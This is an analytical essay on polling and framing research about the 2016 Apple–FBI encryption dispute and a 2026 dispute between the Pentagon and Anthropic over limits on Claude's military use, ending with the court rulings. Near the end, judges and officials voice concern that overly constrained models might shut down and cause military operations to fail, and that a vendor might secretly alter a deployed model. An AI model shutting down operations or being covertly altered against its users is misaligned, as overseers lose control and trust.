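iMediaEthics' *Dueling Polls by Pew and Reuters/Ipsos* mainly blamed the wording. It objected that Pew had introduced the subject as a matter of terrorism and barely explained Apple's concern, while Reuters/Ipsos had argued Apple's case at length and left out the FBI's. In other words, Pew leaned on the national-security frame and Reuters/Ipsos on the civil-liberties frame. The objection to Reuters/Ipsos is the stronger one, because Pew at least gave each side one argument and varied their order.

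The site also suspected that Pew's wording had swayed people who knew little about the case. About 60 percent of Pew's respondents had heard only a little or nothing about it, but Pew Research Center's *More Support for Justice Department Than for Apple in Dispute Over Unlocking* found that they answered much like people who had heard a lot. This counts somewhat against the suspicion, although the wording could have influenced both groups.

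Giving only Apple's argument in a poll question did not always help Apple. Rasmussen Reports' *Is Apple Right To Challenge The FBI?* (2016) found that 50 percent of likely voters disagreed with Apple's decision and 36 percent agreed. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2016), the question had the same agree-or-disagree form as the Reuters/Ipsos one and also gave a reason only for Apple's position. But it described the phone's user as one of the "terrorists who committed the massacre", which may have outweighed the privacy argument. Rasmussen also interviewed by telephone, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of the wording from that of the interview method.

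Other polls suggest that interviewing people online rather than by telephone is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences between the results. Fox News' *Americans are siding with the FBI in iPhone battle with Apple* reported that 51 percent of voters in a Morning Consult survey wanted Apple to unlock the phone and a third did not. That nearly matches Pew's result, although Morning Consult interviews people online. Geller's *More Americans support Apple than FBI in iPhone battle, poll shows* reported that respondents to a March NBC News/*Wall Street Journal* poll, normally a telephone survey, favored Apple by 47 to 42 percent. In a CBS News/*New York Times* poll that month, respondents sided against Apple by 50 to 45 percent.

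The source of an online sample can matter more than the fact that it is online. EMI Research Solutions (2026) asked people whether they supported AI companies working with the government on national security. Support ranged from 22 percent in the lowest panel of respondents to 42 percent in the highest. EMI benefits from showing such gaps because it advises clients to blend panels and sells that service. Even so, part of the 24-point swing could come from the people Ipsos happened to reach. Wording is still the most likely main cause, but to prove it, a pollster would have had to ask each question of a random half of the same sample.

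The Reuters/Ipsos respondents also answered differently depending on the question. More of them backed Apple than opposed it, yet 46 percent agreed that the government should be able to look at data on Americans' phones to protect against terrorism, while 42 percent disagreed. Seventy-five percent said they would not give up the privacy of their own text messages, even to foil a foreign terrorist plot. These questions differ in substance as well as framing, but survey mode cannot explain the different answers.

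Both polls also used the word "unlock", a shared flaw that cannot explain the gap between them. According to WUNC's *Poll* (2016), the court had not literally ordered Apple to unlock the phone, only to help the FBI get past the passcode. "Unlock" makes the request sound like turning a key, which may have reduced support for Apple somewhat in both polls.

### How articles described public opinion

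Pew's survey got the most press attention, according to *Apple vs. FBI* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2016). Lee (2016) wrote in Newsweek's *Over Half of Americans Support FBI Over Apple in Encryption Fight* that the government appeared to be the victor "in the court of public opinion". *Majority of Americans back FBI in battle with Apple* (2016) reported that most people supported efforts to "force" Apple to help. But Pew had asked what Apple should do, and someone can think a company should help the police without wanting a court to compel it.

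Exaggeration helped Apple's side too. HSToday ran the headline *Solid Support for Apple in iPhone Encryption Fight* for a result of 46 percent. Reuters reported its own poll better, explaining in a story reprinted by the Lincoln Daily News how its question differed from Pew's.

Frame sponsors could also use polls to support their case. On the blog Daring Fireball, Gruber (2016) wrote that the Justice Department was touting the CBS/*New York Times* result, although the government's lead had narrowed since the Pew poll. He also objected to the word "unlock".

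In *How did Americans Really Think About the Apple/FBI Dispute?*, Lee and Tenenboim (2019) found that 73.7 percent of the articles in their sample made the same potentially misleading claim about how the American public felt. Of those articles, 45.6 percent offered no empirical evidence for the claim. Only 27.4 percent contained no poll results, so some apparently cited a poll that did not support the claim.

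Lee and Tenenboim concluded that 97.4 percent of the articles that cited Pew's survey had inadvertently created an "unsubstantiated social reality". They connect this with Pew, so they presumably meant the claim that Americans as a whole sided with the FBI. Their judgment is a little harsh on reporters who wrote on February 22, when Pew had just published its survey and Reuters/Ipsos had not yet published its own. It is fairer to articles that appeared after the polls had begun to conflict.

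Lee and Tenenboim then ran an experiment and found that these portrayals affected readers by changing what they believed Americans collectively thought about the dispute. They connect this with "impersonal influence", the effect on people of what they believe about the views or experiences of strangers.

Changing readers' guesses about public opinion is different from changing their own opinions. Someone who reads that 51 percent of the country supports the FBI may revise her guess about the country and still side with Apple. A mistaken guess could still matter, for example by making her less willing to speak up or making a senator think a vote was risky, but the experiment did not show either effect. Other experiments measure people's own support for a policy.

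### Three polls on Anthropic

Three American polls from February and March 2026 asked about the dispute over Claude or closely described it. Morning Consult conducted two of them. It conducted the earliest, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wanted Congress to settle the limits on military AI by law. It conducted the other, *National Tracking Poll* (2026), for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the supply-chain-risk designation. Change Research, a polling firm, named no outside sponsor for its *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

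| | ITIF | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Change Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | February 25 | March 6–8 | March 8–12 |
| Sample | 1,976 adults | 2,200 adults | 1,541 registered voters |
| Main choice | Penalizing Anthropic is "government overreach that sets a dangerous precedent", or it is "necessary for national security" | What the government should do if a company refuses "domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons" | Anthropic, whose rules aim "to prevent misuse", or Hegseth, who says AI companies have "a duty to support national defense without conditions" |
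| Result | Overreach 47%, necessary 29% | Negotiate 41%, ban the company 16%, require it to allow the uses 12%, not sure 31% | Anthropic 47%, Hegseth 31%, not sure 21% |
| Had heard little or nothing | 56% | Not asked | Not reported |
| Frames supplied | Retaliation against national-security | Civil-liberties | Obedience, against an argument about safety |

Americans for Responsible Innovation published its questions in full. ITIF and Change Research summarized most of theirs, so the table's wording of those questions may differ slightly from what respondents read.

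Only 12 percent of ITIF's sample had heard "a lot" about this dispute, compared with 39 percent of Pew's sample for Apple's dispute in 2016. Many of ITIF's respondents must have learned most of what they knew about it from the question itself. Awareness probably rose after Trump's ban on February 27, but neither of the March polls reported awareness levels.

ITIF's poll took place before that ban, so its question about "penalizing" Anthropic referred only to a threat, and the results do not measure opinion of the designation itself. Responses depended on how specific the question was. Two-thirds of adults agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government wants something else. When the alternative was requiring companies to give the military full access, 53 percent said companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as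 domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and 29 percent preferred full access. Among Republicans, support dropped from 65 percent on the general question to 43 percent on the specific one.

The question from Americans for Responsible Innovation described the company's refusal in terms close to Anthropic's own and left out the Pentagon's argument that existing law was enough. It also omitted the most obvious option, buying AI from another company, which even Amodei accepted. The ban listed as an answer was much harsher than the real designation, since it would have kept the company from doing any business in the United States. "Negotiate limits or safeguards" was therefore the only mild choice, and the 41 percent who chose it may have disagreed about what should happen if the talks failed.

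Change Research's question was more balanced because it gave a reason for each side. But it named Hegseth, and the interviews took place after Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left" company, so many respondents may have been choosing a party. Democrats preferred Anthropic by 78 to 4 percent, and Republicans preferred Hegseth by 62 to 14. In the earlier ITIF poll, Republicans who knew of the dispute were almost evenly divided, with 44 percent calling a penalty necessary and 39 percent calling it overreach. Differences between the samples and questions could explain part of this, but the shift is consistent with the dispute having become partisan between the two polls. Apple's dispute was much less partisan. In Pew's poll, 56 percent of Republicans and 55 percent of Democrats wanted Apple to unlock the phone.

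The obedience frame had less support in another Change Research question, which used no names. Asked about a company that did not want the military to use its AI for certain purposes, 42 percent of respondents said the company should decide and 23 percent wanted a compromise. Another 17 percent said the military should be able to use any important American technology whether or not the company agreed.

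### A different question, a different majority

*Anthropic and US government split is a marketing lesson for defense tech* (Robbins, 2026) reported a March survey of 1,000 people by the public relations firm TEAM LEWIS. In the survey, 48 percent approved of the government labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and 24 percent disapproved. These respondents supported a penalty by 24 points, while ITIF's had opposed one by 18. That 42-point gap is bigger than the one in 2016.

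The label itself is a plausible reason. "Supply-chain risk" sounds like a finding by specialists, and 30 percent of ITIF's respondents were unsure what to think of such designations. Someone who has never heard of the dispute might reasonably approve of the government identifying a risk. "Penalizing" a company suggests that it has done something the government dislikes. In the TEAM LEWIS survey, 61 percent said that AI companies should have a say in decisions about military AI, while 24 percent wanted government alone to decide. Robbins doesn't give the exact wording of the question about the label, and the firm uses the survey to sell communications advice to defense companies, so this result deserves less weight than one with a published questionnaire.

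The wording of questions about surveillance seems to matter just as much. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found 45 percent in favor of the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes" and 44 percent against. When Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether the government should be allowed to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements" of citizens, 62 percent said no and 24 percent said yes. Only Quinnipiac's question gave a purpose for the surveillance, and only the other said who would be watched. People could support the first and reject the second without contradiction, so neither result shows what the public thinks of "AI surveillance" in general.

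A poll by the campaign group Demand Progress shows a similar contrast within one sample. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) found that 53 percent of likely voters thought the government should not be able to compel AI companies to give unrestricted access for military operations. When the purpose was to analyze citizens' personal data, 66 percent objected. Because the same sample was asked about compulsion in both cases, the 13-point difference is better evidence of the civil-liberties frame's effect than any comparison between polls.

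Later pollsters also framed the dispute in their questions. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between March 23 and April 3 so people could answer freely. But it told them that Anthropic had been "blacklisted" after refusing the Pentagon, wording that already suggests retaliation.

### How the numbers grew

Sponsors overstated some of the 2026 results before the press reported them. In its memo for ITIF, Morning Consult reported that 50 percent of people *aware of the dispute* saw a penalty as overreach. The memo's list of key results gave 47 percent, apparently for all adults. ITIF's press release changed this to "50 percent of Americans". The news aggregator Briefly then said in its summary of a news story, *Anthropic's Pentagon fight boosts Claude to No. 1 on app stores*, that "over half of Americans" believed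 the government had overreached. The error is only a few points, but the poll had not found a majority.

*New Poll* (Rocco, 2026), a press release from Americans for Responsible Innovation, claimed in its headline that three-quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. This is about right for weapons, because 73 percent wanted a human operator to approve lethal force. It is wrong for surveillance, because only 57 percent supported limits on the government's use of it, although 76 percent were concerned about it. The question about concern began by telling respondents that "some experts warn" of unprecedented surveillance, which may have raised the 76 percent figure.

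According to the Demand Progress headline, voters oppose the use of AI for "war", but the poll asked whether the government could force companies to provide it. Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but reported in the same paragraph that the positions reverse among Republicans.

Politicians also made claims about public opinion. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, called the red lines policies that "vast majorities of Americans support" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026). ITIF's poll, published the day before, supports his claim well on weapons, since 79 percent wanted a human always to make the final decision on lethal force. The support is weaker on surveillance, where 54 percent called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and 30 percent called it necessary. Even people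 who favor both limits may share the Pentagon's objection to a company imposing them.

### Opinion without a company dispute

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of opinion on military AI that did not ask people to side with a company or a government. Ipsos questioned 1,000 people online in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) in January 2026, before most of the public had heard of Anthropic's contract. The survey was part of a regular one run by a Bavarian research institute where two of the three researchers work.

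Respondents rated six uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". Three were non-lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were lethal: identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. This design let the researchers compare the effect of lethality with the effect of taking humans out of the decision.

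Support was higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as the AI took over more of the decision. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in all nine countries. People did not reject military AI as a whole, however. The best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a hawkish view of military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted attitudes to the fully autonomous system much better than attitudes to the other five uses.

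Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw greater risks in AI in general were somewhat more likely to support its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may regard a dangerous technology as one their country cannot do without. Gallup found in 2025 that Americans' support for developing AI-enabled weapons similarly depended on whether other nations developed them first. If Jungherr and colleagues are right, news stories that stress how dangerous AI is will not necessarily win support for a company that wants to restrict it, and could help the Pentagon's case instead. Their survey found only an association, so it cannot show that warnings have this effect.

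The findings apply more directly to Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons than to its red line on surveillance, because none of the six scenarios involved a government watching its own citizens. They also don't show who people think should set the limits. Someone who considers an autonomous weapon inappropriate might want a company to refuse to supply it or a legislature to ban it.

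## Experiments on security and civil-liberties frames

Polls that word a question differently usually also reach different people, so a gap between their results doesn't prove that the wording mattered. In a framing experiment, researchers avoid this problem by recruiting one set of participants, randomly assigning each person a version of a text, and then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, party, knowledge and even traits nobody measured. If the groups' average answers then differ by more than chance would normally produce, researchers can attribute the gap to the difference between the texts.

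Lee and Tenenboim's experiment on the Apple dispute measured what readers believed about other Americans, but most framing experiments measure readers' own opinions. The main experiments on security and civil liberties concern marchers, activists, surveillance and weapons. None involves a company that refuses a government's demand, so any conclusion drawn from them about Anthropic's dispute is an inference.

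### Free speech against public order

*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) reports an experiment that made the Klan rally a standard example of framing. Participants watched one of two local news stories about a rally, which treated it either as a matter of free speech or as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free-speech story were more tolerant of the Klan. A second experiment, using a simulated electronic news service, had the same result.

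The researchers also tested why the framing had this effect. The story people had seen changed how important they considered public order. Free speech and public order came to mind about equally easily whichever story they had seen, which is evidence against the theory that a frame works by making certain ideas come to mind more easily.

Hopkins and Mummolo (2017), in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*, describe a formula for this kind of change. A person's attitude is the sum of her considerations, each multiplied by the weight she gives it. Suppose a reader favors limits on surveillance (+2) and dislikes anything that weakens the military (−2). If she weights the two equally, she is neutral about Anthropic's refusal:

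(2 × 0.5) + (−2 × 0.5) = 0

A story that dwells on surveillance might shift her weights to 0.7 and 0.3, which moves her attitude to +0.8. A story about endangered soldiers could reverse the weights and move it to −0.8. A story could also move her attitude to +0.8 without changing the weights, if she learns from it that agencies buy location records without a warrant and this raises her first consideration from 2 to 3.6. Only the change in weights is framing in the strict sense, and researchers can't tell from her final answer which change took place.

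Free speech and public order are familiar ideas, so the Klan experiment is a fairly clean test of emphasis. But more than half of the respondents in ITIF's February poll had heard little or nothing about the dispute over Claude, so early news stories probably changed both what such people knew and what they considered important.

### One activist or a whole group

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran a series of experiments on news about government surveillance. In *Personifying the Radical*, Keum, Hillback and colleagues (2005) tested whether it matters if a story is about a group or one of its members.

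The 650 participants first picked from a list of six well-known campaign groups the one they liked most and the one they disliked most. Each then read an invented story about an extremist offshoot of one of the two. Someone who liked Greenpeace, for example, might read about the "Earth Defense Front". In every story the FBI was monitoring the target because of an unspecified possible threat. Half the participants read about the group as a whole, and the rest about one member, Greg Anderson.

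Afterward, participants rated how concerned they were about violence by extremists and how willing they were to tolerate the group's members teaching in public schools, holding rallies and spreading their views. Both scales went up to 10.

| | Story about one member | Story about the group |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about violence, liked cause | 4.61 | 5.13 |
| Concern about violence, disliked cause | 5.70 | 5.35 |
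| Tolerance, liked cause | 7.52 | 7.23 |
| Tolerance, disliked cause | 6.48 | 6.99 |

Across all participants, tolerance did not differ significantly between those who read about an individual, Anderson, and those who read about a group. The choice of story mattered only in combination with what readers already thought of the cause. Readers of the Anderson story were 1.04 points more tolerant of a cause they liked than of one they disliked. Among readers of the group story, the gap was 0.24 points, which was not statistically significant.

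The effect was small, explaining only 1 or 2 percent of the variation in answers that other factors left unexplained. The participants were 413 students and 237 residents of one Wisconsin county, and almost two-thirds were liberal. The analysis adjusted for how many pages of the story people chose to read and, when measuring tolerance, for their concern about violence. The frame could have influenced both, so adjusting for them gives up part of the benefit of random assignment.

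Two members of the team, McLeod and Shah, later argued in *News Frames and National Security* that journalists' habit of building stories around individual targets led Americans to accept limits on the civil liberties of a range of groups. Their book covers several experiments from 2002 to 2004, but this experiment supports a narrower claim. The story about Anderson made people who disliked the cause less tolerant of it, while people who liked the cause became, if anything, more tolerant.

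Coverage of the Pentagon dispute focused mostly on two men, Amodei and Hegseth. If the Wisconsin result applies here, stories about Amodei's conscience or his "God complex" would have pushed his admirers and critics further apart without helping either side overall. The sharp party split in Change Research's March poll is consistent with that, but Trump's attacks on the company could also have caused it. The comparison is also loose because Anderson was an activist whom the FBI was watching, while Amodei runs a powerful company.

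### Giving surveillance a purpose

*Will You Accept the Government's Friend Request?* (Siegel, 2013) describes an online survey of 883 registered American voters in October 2008. Half were asked whether they agreed with the government "monitoring internet usage". For the other half, the question added that the government was doing so "in an effort to prevent terrorism", which made a large difference to the answers.

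Answers ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), with 2 as neutral. Among people who never used social networks, adding the phrase raised average support for monitoring by 0.82 points, from 0.98 to about 1.80. That is a big effect for one phrase, but the average was still slightly below neutral.

The effect was weaker among frequent users of social networks. It shrank by about 0.15 points with each step up a six-step scale of daily use, so it was close to zero for the heaviest users. Siegel suggests that these users had already thought about what they gave up by sharing information online, and predicts that the growth of social networks will make the public harder to sway.

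The evidence for this second finding is much weaker. Only 41 participants spent an hour or more a day on these sites, and only 13 spent two hours or more, so the estimate for heavy users assumes that the effect declines linearly. That decline is only marginally significant. Siegel could randomly assign the wording but not people's habits, so the heavy users of 2008 may have differed from everyone else in age or politics. Just over a quarter of the sample used social networks at all, and today's users may not be equally resistant.

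Quinnipiac's respondents split evenly over surveillance in March 2026, while those of Americans for Responsible Innovation mostly opposed it. Only Quinnipiac's question stated a purpose for the surveillance, and Siegel's experiment on wording makes it more likely that this contributed to the gap.

Pentagon officials could probably have softened opposition to AI surveillance by linking it to terrorism. But they maintained that they had no plans for mass surveillance of Americans, and they could hardly defend such surveillance as a counterterrorism measure without confirming Anthropic's fear.

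*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2015 online experiment in the United States in which support for autonomous weapons varied with how they were described. When the description said that the weapons would protect American soldiers and work better than the alternatives, 61 percent of participants supported them. Support was 41 percent when the description said that the weapons were for attack and no more effective than the alternatives.

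The 20-point difference is large, but the two descriptions differed in both the weapons' purpose and their performance. Amodei disputed the factual claim about performance when he called current models "not reliable enough". His argument would therefore help Anthropic most with people who might otherwise accept autonomous weapons as a way to protect soldiers. Michael's example of hypersonic missiles flying toward the United States should help the Pentagon because it presents autonomy as defense.

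### How far the effects spread

A frame would be more powerful if it changed opinions on many issues at once. Hopkins and Mummolo tested whether frames do this in December 2011 with 3,318 American adults. About a quarter read nothing, and the rest read one or two short arguments attributed to an unnamed senator. The argument about terrorism recalled September 11 and called for more frequent searches of suspicious people boarding planes, trains and buses. The others dealt with crime, health care and economic stimulus. Participants then said whether the government should spend more or less on these four issues and on aid to the poor.

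The terrorism argument raised support for spending against terrorism by 3.99 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This was 16 percent of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), an effect most researchers would call small. The argument had no detectable effect on the other four issues, including crime. The argument against stimulus spending had the largest effect, 5.5 points, and it also affected only its own issue.

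There was some spillover between similar issues. The crime argument raised support for anti-terrorism spending by 2.97 points, more than its effect on support for anti-crime spending. Both issues involve physical danger and preventing attacks. Still, Hopkins and Mummolo concluded that framing effects are narrow. They had chosen already prominent issues, which should have made spillover easier to find.

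The result suggests that an advantage in one dispute would not help either side in the next. A reader whom Anthropic persuaded in February that AI surveillance is dangerous would have had little reason to take its side in June, when the issue was hacking. Likewise, people who supported the Pentagon's demand would not necessarily support opening encrypted phones, though the two issues are similar enough that some spillover is plausible.

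In the same data, the terrorism argument had a modest effect compared with party loyalty. Across the five spending questions, strong Republicans' answers were about 24 points more conservative than strong Democrats', a gap about six times as large as the argument's effect.

### Competing frames, time and party

In most of these experiments, each participant read one version of a story and answered questions immediately afterward, whereas people who followed the Anthropic dispute usually heard from both sides. Chong and Druckman studied exposure to competing frames in experiments on urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They found that competition changes but does not eliminate the frames' influence, and that a frame's quality matters more than how often people encounter it.

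Under the formula for attitudes, competing frames can weaken each other. If one story shifts the weight a reader gives to different concerns toward surveillance, and another shifts it equally far toward the military, her attitude returns to where it started. When one frame is more convincing, some of its effect remains, and repeating the weaker frame does little to increase its influence.

On February 26 the Pentagon and Anthropic each published their arguments, and many news reports quoted both. The experiments would predict little net change in opinion among people who read such reports, and more among people who heard only one side. They would also predict that the Pentagon gained more from one good example of a mission that the red lines had obstructed than from reposting an insult many times.

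The effect of competing messages depends on their timing. In later experiments on urban growth and the Patriot Act, the surveillance law Congress passed after September 11, Chong and Druckman separated the messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stick to it.

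People often hear about the rulings in a court case weeks apart. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25. The September news would probably have influenced casual readers more, while readers who had studied Lin's reasoning might not have changed their minds. A poll taken in early September could therefore have misrepresented the lasting effect of Lin's ruling on public opinion.

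In *Who Said What?*, Hartman and Weber (2009) found that frames influenced people with a strong ideological identity only when the speaker shared their ideology. In a second experiment, they showed 259 participants competing frames at the same time, and the results only partly supported their hypotheses.

On this evidence, Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" would have persuaded committed conservatives and had little effect on committed liberals. Criticism of the ban would have persuaded conservatives most if it came from a conservative source, such as the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorial board. The finding also suggests that it mattered how prominently news reports mentioned that Biden had appointed Lin, since conservative readers would have learned from this that the ruling came from the other side.

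### An experiment on an AI company's refusal

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that varies how a story describes an AI company's refusal, but researchers have tested how descriptions of AI itself affect readers' views.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of articles with or without humanlike descriptions of it, and answered questions again. This procedure is useful because measuring each person twice makes small changes easier to detect, although the first round of questions may alert people to the study's purpose.

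A researcher could adapt this procedure to test the frames in the Anthropic dispute. Every participant would read a short news report about an invented AI company that refuses to let the Pentagon use its model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that the government then blacklists. An invented company is preferable because many people now have an opinion of Anthropic. The core facts would be the same in six versions:

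| Version | Headline and opening | Extra facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The company and the Pentagon fail to agree on a contract | None |
| Civil-liberties | The company refuses to help watch Americans | None |
| Arrogance | Technology executives overrule elected leaders | None |
| Both frames | The two claims together, in random order | None |
| Civil-liberties with facts | As in the civil-liberties version | Agencies can buy location records without a warrant |
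| Arrogance with facts | As in the arrogance version | An official describes having to call the company for an exception |

The last two versions respond to a problem that McLeod and Shah raise. They doubt that anyone can isolate a frame completely, and suggest that frames may get their real power from the facts that accompany them. Comparing the versions with and without extra facts would give an estimate of how much those facts contribute.

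The report would also randomly describe the chief executive as a donor to Democrats or to Republicans, to test Landrith's suspicion that Anthropic's admirers would object to similar conditions from Elon Musk. *Interpreting and Tolerating Speech* describes a similarly structured experiment, which varied the content of a speech critical of American foreign policy, the speaker's apparent ethnicity, and how elites described the speech. This let the researchers compare the influence of the elites' description with that of the speech itself.

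The questions afterward should separate issues that the 2026 polls often combined. For example, a person may think that a company can refuse a contract term, that the Pentagon can then buy elsewhere, and that blacklisting the company is wrong. Participants would also say whether Congress should set the limits. For autonomous weapons, the researcher could use the seven-point ratings of Jungherr and colleagues to compare the results with theirs from nine countries. A question about access to encrypted phones would test whether any effect spread to other issues, and a second interview two weeks later would show how much of it lasted.

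The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect the size of Hopkins and Mummolo's terrorism argument, 0.16 of a standard deviation, each version needs the following number of readers:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.16² ≈ 610

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 to the 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Six versions would require about 3,700 people, plus extra to replace those who skip the second interview. Detecting the same 0.16 difference between a frame's effects on Democrats and on Republicans would take about four times as many people for each pair of versions.

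## What court records and policy decisions show about the effects of coverage

Experiments can show that a news story changed readers' opinions, but not that it led an official or a judge to act differently. Showing that requires evidence from the decisions themselves, and officials and judges seldom write down how the press influenced them. In a rare exception, the Pentagon listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among its reasons for designating the company a supply-chain risk.

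### "Hostile manner through the press"

Emil Michael made the complaint in his March 2 memo justifying the designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes it at length. According to Michael, Anthropic had turned from a manageable business problem into "an unacceptable national security threat" for four reasons:

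- Anthropic insisted on terms that constrained the Pentagon more than the law did.
- It asserted "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
- It exploited the talks for publicity and acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Its leaders questioned the use of Claude at a time of active military operations.

The memo is strong evidence that Anthropic's publicity angered the Pentagon, but much weaker evidence about framing, because Michael objected to how Anthropic behaved toward journalists, not to how any outlet told the story. He might have written the same memo if every newspaper had used the arrogance frame.

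The Pentagon was using the press too, but the government treated only Anthropic's publicity as a security concern. In early February, Michael complained to reporters that Anthropic wanted to sell AI to the department without letting it do "Department of War things". The government's file on the designation includes news articles from January and February that relied on "people familiar with the matter". Michael and Amodei both mentioned the "noise" in their emails.

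### Judge Lin's First Amendment reasoning

Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. Judge Lin had to decide whether the government broke the law when it also barred Anthropic from every federal agency, told military contractors to cut commercial ties with the company, and labeled it a supply-chain risk.

To win a First Amendment retaliation claim, a plaintiff has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motivating factor in the response. The government can still win by proving it would have done the same thing without the speech.

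The government did not contest the point about deterrence but argued that refusing a contract term is conduct, not speech. Lin answered in March that Anthropic was speaking on a matter of public concern when it publicly explained its refusal, whatever the legal status of the private talks.

As evidence of motive, Lin relied on Michael's memo and the posts of February 27. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and both he and Trump had accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure rather than tough bargaining, because neither side disputed that the private talks had been "cordial and amicable".

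The officials' framing of the dispute therefore became evidence against them. Lin contrasted the dispute with a challenge by a federal employees' union to one of Trump's executive orders. In that case, an appeals court had found no retaliation because the hostile remarks were in talking points that accompanied the order. In Anthropic's case, the announcements themselves contained the hostile remarks. Hegseth's legal position would probably have been stronger if he had not accused Anthropic of arrogance in his post.

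The Pentagon denied retaliating against Anthropic. In March its lawyers argued that nothing would have happened to the company if it had accepted the contract term. Lin called this the wrong question. A company that accepts the term has no refusal to publicize, so the government's comparison changed both the bargaining position and the speech and cannot separate their effects. The right comparison is with a company that refuses the term without publicizing its refusal.

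By August the government was using that comparison and claiming that it "still would have assessed the same risk" if Anthropic had made no public statements. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this claim. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the government gave it a top-secret facility clearance, and nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. The court took this as a concession that accepting the contract term would not have protected the company.

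The timing is less conclusive than Lin suggests. The penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement, but that statement also announced the refusal, and Hegseth had threatened two days earlier to impose the designation if Anthropic refused. Michael wrote in a March 4 email that the two sides were "very close", which undercuts the claim that officials feared sabotage but is consistent with a penalty for either refusing or criticizing. Michael's memo and the February posts are better evidence that the criticism mattered.

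### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had sent it two letters, each based on a different procurement law. Section 3252 of Title 10 lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under it.

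| Date in 2026 | Court | Procurement law | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Northern District of California (Lin) | Section 3252 | Blocked the ban, the contractor boycott and the designation while the case continued |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | Refused to suspend the designation while the case continued |
| August 27 | Northern District of California (Lin) | Section 3252 | Ruled that the government's measures were illegal |
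| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Section 4713 | Upheld the designation by 2 to 1 |

Lin also applied the Constitution and the law on how agencies make decisions. In August she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and had denied it a hearing before imposing the penalties. She rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Neither of her decisions required the Pentagon to use Claude.

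The two courts' conclusions about procurement law are compatible because they concern different statutes. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and Lin found that openly insisting on contract limits did not make Anthropic a likely saboteur. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the September opinion by the AI news site Bot Mutiny, explains that section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this requires no bad motive, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which is narrower.

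The courts also looked at different stages of Claude's use. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon deploys it. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains each new version and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Reuters quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

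The majority and Lin reached conflicting conclusions about retaliation. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting regulation. Lin had focused instead on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. The majority's finding that the Pentagon did not punish support for regulation does not explain why Michael complained about the press in his memo.

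Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Section 4713 covers only deceptive and subversive acts because it lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that, on the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

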